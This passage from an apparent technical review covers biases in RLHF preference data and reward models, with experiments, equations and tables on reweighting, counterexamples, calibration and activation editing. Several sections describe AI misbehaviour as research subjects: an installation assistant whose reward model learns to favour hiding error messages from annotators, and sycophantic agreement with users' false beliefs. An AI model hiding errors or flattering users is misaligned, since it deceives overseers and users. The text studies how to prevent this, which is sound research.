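perceived score = sum of (believed amount of each feature × value of that feature)

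If the developer knows what annotators believe, different comparisons can reveal what they value. The pair of answers above gives the equation 0.5 × (value of correctness) + (value of length) = 1.0, which has many solutions. A second pair can identify the right one if its answers are equally long and annotators think one is 50 percentage points more likely to be correct. If 73% choose that answer, correctness is worth 2.0 and length is worth nothing. If the votes split evenly, correctness is worth nothing and length is worth 1.0.

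Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that the developer's list of features doesn't have to match the evaluator's exactly, as long as it can represent the evaluator's beliefs and values. They suggest building such a list from the internal representations of large AI models, but they don't test this proposal experimentally.

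Even a perfect model of annotators' beliefs isn't always enough to recover their preferences. Lang and colleagues return to the assistant that can hide error messages while installing software. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If annotators think the two cases are equally likely and value the log at 4, the true values of the two cases could be 4 and 4, or 0 and 8. The votes determine only the average, so a reward model could still learn to favor hiding errors.

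The team tested this in four versions of the installation task with a simulated annotator. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that took the annotator's limited view into account found it in three versions, although the team attributes one of these successes to luck. In some versions, standard training failed in a different way. A short log might have made the annotator think nothing had been installed, so the trained policy produced long logs that the annotator didn't want. The team also proves that if the beliefs determine the rewards, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the rewards.

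Annotators' choices may also depend on what they think the AI system can do. A fast route along a cliff is best for an expert driver but dangerous for a system that will copy it badly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Before comparing 15 pairs of clips, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. The analysis included 46 people in each group and used only answers given with very high confidence. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

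Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should ideally judge by what the system will be able to do after training. In a simulated maze with dangerous squares, they varied how often the system moved at random and how often the labeler expected it to. Accurate expectations gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. But correcting a false belief doesn't guarantee a better policy, because at the fourth rate, labelers who wrongly expected perfect control did better, with an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5.

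### What can supply the missing information?

Developers can use verified answers to estimate the size of a bias if annotators judge those answers too. Suppose a math problem has two correct solutions, and annotators choose the longer one 73% of the time. A developer who cares only about correctness can assume that length has no value on these pairs and estimate a length bias of 1.0. But the longer solution may be easier to follow, in which case some of the preference is reasonable.

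Using the same estimate for questions that nobody can check assumes that annotators are equally biased on them, but they may rely more on length when they can't judge the content. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. For problems that arise because annotators see only part of what the system did, Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap labels with a smaller number of expensive ones from annotators who can see all of it.

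*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well each annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. This is an alternative to making the judgments more reliable, for example by asking only easy questions or giving annotators an AI assistant. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjustment produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. The developer still needs some basis for predicting when an annotator will be unreliable.

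Expert labels are another reference point. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the level of the bias from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased. The votes already show how much annotators differ in bias, so one annotator's true bias is enough to calculate everyone else's. For example, if experts split evenly on pairs where other annotators choose the longer answer 73% of the time, the others have a bias of 1.0 toward longer answers.

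The set of expert labels can't be too small, however. Even with pairs of answers that are equal apart from length, estimating the value of length to within 0.2 with 95% confidence would take about 400 independent expert votes. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.2 is enough to move a policy from 50% long answers to 88%. The method also assumes that the experts are unbiased and want the same things as the people who will use the model. A beginner may need an explanation that a specialist finds unnecessary, and the votes alone can't show whether the difference comes from expertise or a different preference.

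Giving annotators more time or better tools can reveal part of a bias. If the share choosing the longer answer falls from 73% to 60% after they check the answers carefully, the log-odds fall from 1.0 to 0.4. The drop of 0.6 measures how much bias the checking removed, assuming the annotators' real preferences stayed the same. The remaining 0.4 could be a real preference or a mistake that careful checking didn't correct.

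Reflection can also change what people want, or make their answers depend on which arguments they hear. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about risk. Some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one answer. A developer who treats the later judgment as correct assumes that the discussion improved people's reasoning and didn't simply persuade them.

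In ordinary data, longer answers may win because they also contain better information. Experiments that change only one attribute, such as length, rule out that explanation, but they still measure v + b. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers to show that structure affected people's choices, but their experiment couldn't show whether it should have.

Such an experiment can measure bias directly if the developer knows what the change is worth. Padding that only repeats earlier sentences should have no positive value, so any preference for it is a mistake. But annotators may respond differently to padding and to useful detail, so the result may not apply to all long answers. An assumption about what a change is worth is easiest to defend for the names that Ferrara and colleagues added to the ends of answers, because a signature doesn't change the quality of the advice.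 Deciding what length or a warm tone is worth is partly a moral choice.

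## Can reweighting or editing the data remove a bias?

A developer can also leave the preference model as it is and change the data, by giving suspect labels less weight, reversing them, or adding new pairs that go against the bias. Each method has greatly reduced a bias in at least one experiment. But reweighting only works if some labels are sound, and the developer needs a second judge, a benchmark or better-informed annotators to identify them.

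### How much weight it takes to outvote a bias

Suppose four annotators compare the same two answers. Three choose the answer that appeals to a bias, and one chooses the sound answer. If the sound label has weight w₁ and each biased label has weight w₂, training minimizes

−w₁ log σ(Δ) − 3w₂ log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the sound answer's reward minus the biased answer's. The minimum is at

Δ = log(w₁ / 3w₂)

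With equal weights, Δ is −1.10 and the biased answer gets a higher reward than the sound one. This order reverses only if the sound answer's label has more than three times the weight of each biased label. With ten times the weight, Δ is 1.20.

The right weights can have the same effect as the bias term in BA-DPO. If 73% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers, multiplying the weight of every label that favors the longer answer by e⁻¹, or 0.37, makes the weighted votes equal, at 27 to 27. It also subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of choosing the longer answer when the answers differ in quality. But the developer has to choose the 0.37, because the size of the bias can't be determined from the votes.

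The weights must also differ between the two sides of a comparison. Halving the weight of all four labels in the example leaves Δ at −1.10. Group-DRO achieved little for a similar reason.

### Lowering κ for answers that look biased

Horter and colleagues use an AI judge to tell the labels apart. For each label, the judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The estimate then sets the rationality parameter for that label:

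κ = σ(steepness × (threshold − D))

The main experiment used a steepness of 30 and a threshold of 0.40. A chosen answer with a D of 0.3 gets a κ of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets a κ of 0.05. The reward model then trains on the loss −log σ(κ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

κ isn't exactly a weight, because it is inside the logistic function, but the same threshold applies. When the two rewards are equal, each label contributes a gradient of size κ/2 to the difference between them. One sound label therefore outweighs three biased ones only if its κ is more than three times theirs. Lowering κ equally for every label only rescales the rewards.

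The team tested the method on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. They reduced each question to a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, then simulated annotators with three labels for the biased answer and one for the sound answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and tested that model on 2,900 new questions. Before this training, the model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

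| Biased labels per sound label | Ratio of κ needed | Sound answers with κ = 1 | Sound answers with adjusted κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | More than 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | More than 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Neither other fixed values of κ nor random values did better than κ = 1 on the three-to-one data. In a smaller test with 205 questions, the team tried scoring only how likely the question was to trigger a bias, without considering which answer the annotator chose. The model then gave sound answers 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% with no correction and 54.6% when the judge scored the chosen answer. This matches the calculation, since a score for the question lowers κ equally for sound and biased labels.

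### How good does the judge have to be?

The formula is so steep that even a slight preference by the judge produces a large difference in κ. If the sound answer has a D of 0.48 and the biased answer 0.52, their κ values are 0.083 and 0.027, a ratio of 3.1. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the judge ranks the two answers correctly, and hardly at all on how confident it is.

The results for individual biases fit this. On the 21 types of bias where the judge ranked the answers correctly more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed κ. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, it was at most one point higher. A developer who can't find a judge that recognizes a particular bias should expect almost no benefit from this method.

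Across all types, the judge was right 82% of the time, but only after the team used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types where its scores pointed the wrong way and reversed those scores. The team also set the steepness and threshold using a validation set with known answers. The method therefore needs some verified answers, though far fewer than relabeling the data would.

Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores. They calculated that the changes to κ would still help more than they hurt when the judge was right only 57% of the time. But they compared average κ values without training new models. To outweigh three biased labels, a sound label must have a κ more than three times as high as theirs, so a small average advantage may not be enough.

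An accurate judge doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the 205-question test, GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked 98% of the pairs correctly, but the trained model gave sound answers only about half the time. The small amount of training data may explain this.

Correcting the bias in this experiment was easier than correcting real annotators' biases in judging open-ended answers, because the biased labels followed a fixed ratio, each question had a known right answer, and the model only had to reply "A" or "B". A judge that scores essays for length bias would have to decide how much of the extra length is useful, which the preference data do not settle.

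### Estimating reliability without judging the answer

Some weighting methods don't need anyone to assess the chosen answer. Horter and colleagues write that the reliability adjustment in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* can use signals such as how long annotators spend, or a model's prediction of how difficult the comparison is.

Such an adjustment gives both sides of a difficult comparison the same low κ, so it can't reverse a biased majority there. It can still help if annotators judge other questions well. For example, a reward model could learn from easy questions that people value accuracy, then apply this to questions whose facts the annotators couldn't check. Question-only scores failed in Horter and colleagues' test, but this doesn't rule out such a benefit, because every question in their data had a biased majority, which left no reliable questions to learn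 from.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a reliability weight w for every comparison, using only the preference data. This is the flip model with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each comparison. With so many free parameters, the model could explain any set of labels, so the method adds a penalty and assumes that most comparisons are reliable. Low weights then go to the minority of labels that don't fit. But when three out of four labels share a bias, the sound labels are the minority and are likely to get low weights, just as they would get low reliability scores under Huang and colleagues' method.

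### A benchmark that separates style from correctness

A developer can also choose weights by their effect on a test of the bias. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built such a test for length and formatting. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes with a right answer and a wrong one:

- For 129 chat prompts, the team had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results.
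- For 228 coding and 529 math problems, GPT-4o generated several answers to each, and automatic checks identified a right one and a wrong one.
- For 284 harmful requests, the right answer is a refusal and the wrong one complies.
- For 157 requests that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the right answer helps and the wrong one refuses.

GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the richer style in the Easy split, the two styles match in the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard split.

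A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. One that always preferred the plainer answer would do the reverse, so a high Hard score alone doesn't show that a model is unbiased. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits. Right and wrong answers in the same style can also differ in length. Among detailed plain-text chat answers, the wrong ones averaged 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so even the Normal split slightly favors a model that prefers shorter answers.

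### Working backward from the benchmark to the weights

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used RM-Bench to choose weights for 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference data. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model on the unweighted pairs. It scored 87.6% on Easy and only 42.4% on Hard, so it relied heavily on style.

Removing each pair in turn and retraining would show how the pair affects the benchmark, but it would take tens of thousands of training runs. The team instead sampled about 400 slightly altered versions of the trained model, all of which stayed close to the original and still fit the training data well. They measured each version's loss on the training pairs and on the benchmark, and checked which losses rose and fell together. The result is the pair's susceptibility:

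susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss)

For example, suppose the versions that do well on one training pair also tend to do well on the Hard split. Then the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. This prediction is exact only for very small changes in weight.

Susceptibilities predict how any set of weights will change the benchmark losses. Patterning reverses the calculation by starting with the desired changes and solving for the weights. The main target was to raise the Easy loss by 2 units and lower the Normal loss by 1 and the Hard loss by 2. The team wanted worse performance on Easy because a reward model that relies less on style should lose its unfair advantage there.

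Many different sets of weights could achieve these three changes, so the method chooses the set that alters the original weights least, as measured by the sum of squared changes. If the only goal were to lower the Hard loss, each pair's weight would change in proportion to its susceptibility, with the sign reversed. With several goals, the calculation also accounts for pairs that affect more than one split. The final weights are

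weight = 1 + α × (the pair's score from this calculation)

The team set the strength α to 250 after trying different values. At this strength, the changes were too large for the theory to guarantee the result, so the team relied on retraining to check whether the weights worked. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights. The team swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs and used the weight's absolute value, so patterning edits some labels as well as reweighting pairs.

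### What patterning gained and lost

The next table shows accuracy after retraining with different weights. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark with different questions. Most figures are averages over five training runs, but the length-only figures come from a single run, in which the unweighted model scored 74.0% on RewardBench 2.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
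|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |
| Based on length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The overall score barely changed because the loss on Easy canceled the gain on Hard. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly. The reward model therefore became less dependent on style without getting better at recognizing correct answers.

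The scores behind the average also differed widely between subjects. On chat prompts, the style bias essentially disappeared, with Easy and Hard scores almost equal at 65.5% and 65.9%. On coding problems, the Hard score stayed at about 29%. Math was in between, with the Hard score rising from 21% to 35%.

The length-only weights show that patterning did more than penalize long answers. The team set these weights from the difference in length between the two answers, scaled to match patterning's weights. The resulting model did much better on Hard than on Easy, so it had acquired a bias against richer answers. But the team didn't search for the best strength, and a weaker length correction might have worked better.

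Evidence that patterning would reduce style bias on new questions is limited, because the team used the same RM-Bench questions to set the weights and measure the improvement. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent test either.

The weights did carry over to other models. Without recalculation, the three-target weights raised Hard scores by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Computing the weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and reusing them within a model family would spread that computation across several models.

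### Tracing a safety failure to 2,112 pairs

Patterning did the most damage on requests that sound harmful but aren't, where accuracy on the Easy split fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The reward model had begun to score short refusals higher than detailed, helpful answers.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected training pairs with the same structure, in which annotators had preferred an answer to a refusal less than half as long. They found 2,112 such pairs, less than 3% of the data. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had reversed labels, which taught the reward model that the refusal was better.

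Length explained only part of this. Other pairs with a similar difference in length had an average weight of 0.56, so patterning reduced the weight of refusal pairs further.

The team then reset the weights of all 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. Accuracy on these requests recovered to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard remained. This is strong evidence that the pairs caused most of the failure. It also shows an advantage of correcting the data, since a developer can inspect the weights and undo the ones that cause harm.

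The version with 15 targets addressed the problem by setting a separate target for each subject and difficulty level. Accuracy on the Easy split for these requests fell by only 1.7 points. But the improvement on Hard was smaller, and the drop on RewardBench 2 was larger.

### Adding counterexamples

A developer can also create new pairs that go against the bias instead of reweighting existing ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five attributes, using four reward models already trained on Skywork data. They selected pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, then asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, for example by filling that answer with unnecessary technical terms. They kept the original chosen answer labeled as the better one.

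The team made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each attribute and continued training the reward models on them. For jargon and structure, they also added 250 ordinary examples to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

On the team's rewritten test pairs, the average rate at which the models disagreed with the majority of people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the answer with the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

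| Attribute | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

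The method worked well for jargon. The rate at which the models chose the answer with more jargon fell from 47.5% to about 22%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. For length, the rate fell from 60.1% to about 45%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results.

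After the training, the models seem to have disagreed with people more often about structure and sycophancy, although the confidence intervals are also consistent with no change. Before it, the models chose answers with these attributes no more often than people did, so training them to choose such answers less often moved them further from people's choices.

Counterexamples can push too far even when every label is correct. Let q be the difference in quality between the two answers and a the reward that the model gives the attribute. A counterexample contributes the loss

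−log σ(q − a)

This loss keeps falling as a falls, even below zero, so the reward model can reduce it by learning to penalize the attribute rather than ignore it. One solution would be to add the attribute to the better answer in an equal number of pairs, each of which contributes −log σ(q + a). When both groups of pairs have the same quality differences, the combined loss is lowest at a = 0. But zero would also be wrong for an attribute that people really value, such as a helpful list.

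The new labels are reliable only if the rewriting doesn't improve the rejected answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a judge that compares the answers and keeps the pair only if the original chosen answer is still better in substance and the bias appears only in the rewritten one. This makes the labels more reliable, but the correction then depends on the judge.

A small share of counterexamples may not be enough in a large mixed dataset. About 11% of the Skywork pairs that Wang, Donoway and Murfet used came from OffsetBias, a dataset created to counter style bias. The unweighted reward model still scored only 42.4% on Hard.

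### When the data contain too few sound labels

If every label on a type of question is biased, no set of positive weights can make the reward model score the sound answer higher. Developers can ignore those labels or reverse them, but reversing them means trusting the person or method that judged them wrong. They may need to collect better labels instead.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and curated them in two stages. In the first stage, people checked a small part of the data, and AI models labeled more of it using the most similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team repeatedly looked for pairs like the ones the current reward model got wrong. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges filtered the rest automatically, leaving a training set of 26 million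 pairs.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on this set scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. The team's earlier reward model of the same size, trained on a much smaller dataset, scored 74.2% on Normal and 49.3% on Hard. The new model improved on both, so it was much better at recognizing correct answers, whereas patterning mainly changed how much style counted.

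The team also took some of the pairs they had discarded, reversed their labels and added them to the training data. This raised the Hard score to 93.5%, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong. But good data didn't remove the bias from every model. The smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, still scored 90.3% on Easy and 54.8% on Hard. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also note that other researchers have since found persistent biases in this series.

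Experiments on parts of the process suggest that human checking made the biggest difference. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, the benefit depended on what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators could use | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
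| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a checking procedure | 74.2 |

Annotators who saw only the conversation and the answers added little improvement. Most of the improvement came from giving annotators more information, which reweighting the original labels could not have supplied.

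Unreliable comparisons between answers may be more useful for correcting the training examples than for training a model directly. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated unreliable feedback with small language models and people working under time limits. With this feedback, DPO did not improve on a model trained only on example answers. They proposed using the comparisons to decide which example answers to replace with better ones, then training on the improved examples.

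Large-scale curation also spreads the judgments of a small group of people. Skywork-Reward-V2 used human-checked labels to guide its AI judges and to train one of the reward models that filtered the remaining data. If the checkers shared a bias that their tools and instructions didn't correct, the automatic stages could have repeated it across millions of pairs.

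## Can the reward or the outputs be adjusted after the bias has been learned?

A developer who discovers a bias after training can subtract it from the reward or adjust the policy's outputs. These corrections need no new preference labels, and some take less than a minute to compute. They work best for attributes that are easy to measure and shouldn't affect the score, and worst for agreement with the user, because agreeing is sometimes right. None of them can make a reward model detect aspects of quality that it never learned.

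### Subtracting the average reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a learned reward as the sum of two parts:

learned reward = quality + b(length)

They estimate b from answers that the reward model has already scored. For an answer of 1,500 characters, they fit a straight line to the rewards of answers with similar lengths, giving more weight to answers closest in length and less to those with unusual rewards. The height of the line at 1,500 characters is the estimate of b. Repeating this at other lengths traces a curve, so the bonus for length doesn't have to grow at a constant rate.

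Suppose the estimate is 2.0 at 1,500 characters and 1.2 at 500. When the reward model compares two answers of these lengths, the correction subtracts 0.8 from the longer answer's advantage. The correction assumes that average quality is the same at every length. If longer answers are better by 0.5 and the bias adds only 0.3, it still removes the whole 0.8. We can't determine how much of the difference is quality and how much is bias from either the scores or the original votes.

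Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. Combining calibration with a small fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. Calibration alone lowered accuracy for five models, by about a point at most. It also cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty alone cut it to 0.21. A single penalty doesn't suit every reward model, because their scores have different scales and some already favor short answers.

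The team also used calibrated rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. They scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and paired the best with the worst. Compared with the original rewards, calibrated rewards raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 7 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

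### A correction that works on average can fail within a prompt

Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, but the calibration curve comes from answers to many different prompts. Subtracting the curve can therefore create a bias where none existed. Suppose length has no effect on a model's rewards. A simple question has answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 1, and a complex question has answers of 500 and 600 words, both with a reward of 3. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.47 per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the rewards gives the shorter answer to each question the higher score.

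Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found this problem in practice. They generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and applied the 2024 method to five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three reward models that had favored longer answers now favored shorter ones. On grade-school math problems, the method lowered average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%.

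Comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt would avoid the mistake in the example. But a developer would then need several scored answers per prompt, and longer answers to a prompt may still be better.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal calculations instead of its final scores. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The team averages the activations for answers with an attribute, such as verbose solutions to math problems, and subtracts the average for concise solutions to the same problems. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction p that represents verbosity. For a new answer with activations h, they remove the part that lies along p:

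new activations = h − (p · h)p

If the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum, w · h, this is equivalent to

new reward = old reward − (w · p)(p · h)

Here p · h is the reward model's internal measure of how verbose the answer is, and w · p is the reward for each unit of verbosity. The correction therefore works whether the reward model gives verbose answers higher or lower rewards. If w · p is zero, the correction changes no rewards.

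To test it, the team generated a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length for each math problem, then used a language model to expand the correct one from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

| Reward model | Short correct solution, before | Short correct solution, after | Long correct solution, before | Long correct solution, after |
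|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (released in 2023) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The oldest model favored long solutions, and the newer ones penalized them. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in all five cases. DeBERTa's high accuracy on long solutions fell to slightly below chance because it had come entirely from the model's preference for length.

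The method also reduced the reward models' bias against hedged answers. The team added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers stated directly. Before the correction, the hedge lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterward, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6, depending on the model.

The correction also made the preference for directness depend more on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. Before the correction, the Skywork Llama model almost always preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Afterward, it preferred the direct version on 65% of the questions where it could identify the correct answer, but on only 34% of the others.

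The correction had mixed results on position bias, a preference for options in certain places on a list. On multiple-choice math problems, it reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the correct option from 27.7 points to 4.3. The Skywork Llama model's standard deviation stayed at about 7.7 points.

Removing the length direction had little effect on general accuracy. The average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, while average accuracy on best-of-64 for math rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, though DeBERTa accounted for all of this gain. For the AlpacaEval tests, the team built a new length direction from the longest and shortest answers to other AlpacaEval prompts, so a developer may need a separate direction for each kind of task.

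Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. In another test, the team added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the level each reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. Removing only half of the component left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

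### Why sycophancy resisted removal

The same method did poorly when Fein and colleagues used it to reduce agreement with answers the user suggested. On MMLU, it cut how often the Allen Institute model accepted a wrong suggestion on questions it could otherwise answer from 50% to 36%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, the model accepted the user's answer only 37% of the time, down from 83%. On math problems, the model accepted wrong suggestions 89% of the time, up from 76%.

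The removed direction represents agreement in general, but the developer wants to remove only mistaken agreement. To test whether the activations distinguish mistaken from justified agreement, the team trained a linear classifier on them. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example of one kind above one of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for length. Removing a single direction can't target only mistaken agreement if the activations barely separate it from justified agreement.

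The team also classifies a preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant. They measured how typical a text was of one language model compared with others, and this correlated with reward at about 0.1 on average and 0.37 at most, for text typical of a Qwen model. But the evidence that this bias resists removal is weaker. A linear classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85 on style, similar to its scores on position, and only 0.53 to 0.62 after the team removed one direction. The team supports the claim mostly by arguing that style is mixed up with content in ways that vary between prompts.

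### Suppressing features instead of a direction

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations as a combination of a few active features. Many features have a recognizable meaning, and the team found one that responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. The team didn't have to train an autoencoder because other researchers have published them for common language models.

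They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. For each feature, they measured how much more active it was in the formatted answers and how consistent the difference was. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Most formatting features were in the first few layers, where a language model processes surface details of the text.

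For comparison, the team subtracted the average difference between activations for formatted and plain text at each layer they edited. The table shows the average accuracy of six Llama-based reward models on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's Hard split, the wrong answers have the richer style.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
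| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM improved accuracy on Hard by 7.3 points and reduced it on Easy by 5.1, a trade-off similar to that of reweighting the data. About 70% of the gap between Easy and Hard remained. The simpler subtraction reduced overall accuracy almost to chance.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a sparse autoencoder is necessary because the average difference mixes formatting with signals of quality. The results of Fein and colleagues suggest otherwise, since their method also starts from an average difference and loses little accuracy. However, they work at the last layer and remove only as much of the direction as each answer contains. Subtracting a fixed amount from every answer at that layer would lower all rewards equally and change no rankings. In earlier layers, the same subtraction also distorts plain answers, and later layers then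 receive activations unlike those in training. This could explain much of the collapse, though the two teams also studied different biases.

Reusing features from one reward model on another saves work but can cause larger errors. Features selected for a Skywork model raised the accuracy of Tulu, another Llama-based reward model, from 33.9% to 62.3% on Hard, but lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% on Easy and reduced its overall score by 6.5 points.

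### How large should a penalty on agreement be?

To counter sycophancy, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce.

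As before, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting λ from an agreeing answer's reward multiplies its weight by exp(−λ/β). Agreement stays at its original rate when the two averages become equal:

m₁ · exp(−λ/β) = m₀

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example of a 60:40 preference for agreement, β is 0.1 and m₁/m₀ is about 58, so the penalty λ is 0.1 × log(58), or about 0.41, which equals the reward gap that the biased votes created. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so training can still favor the better answers within each group.

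The right penalty λ can change with β. In the earlier example where 10% of the corrections had a very high reward, λ is 0.37 at β = 10. At β = 1, it is zero, because training reduces agreement without a penalty.

Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement constant. A constant average can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the reference policy agrees half the time on each of two prompts, and the reward favors agreement by 0.41 on the first and is neutral on the second. At β = 0.1, the single penalty would be about 0.2, and the policy would agree 88% of the time on the first prompt and 12% on the second, which still averages 50%.

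The penalty is meant to stop sycophancy from increasing, so it doesn't remove any sycophancy the reference policy already had. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty is the smallest change that prevents the increase, but they don't test whether it preserves the other benefits of preference training.

### The detector has to withstand optimization

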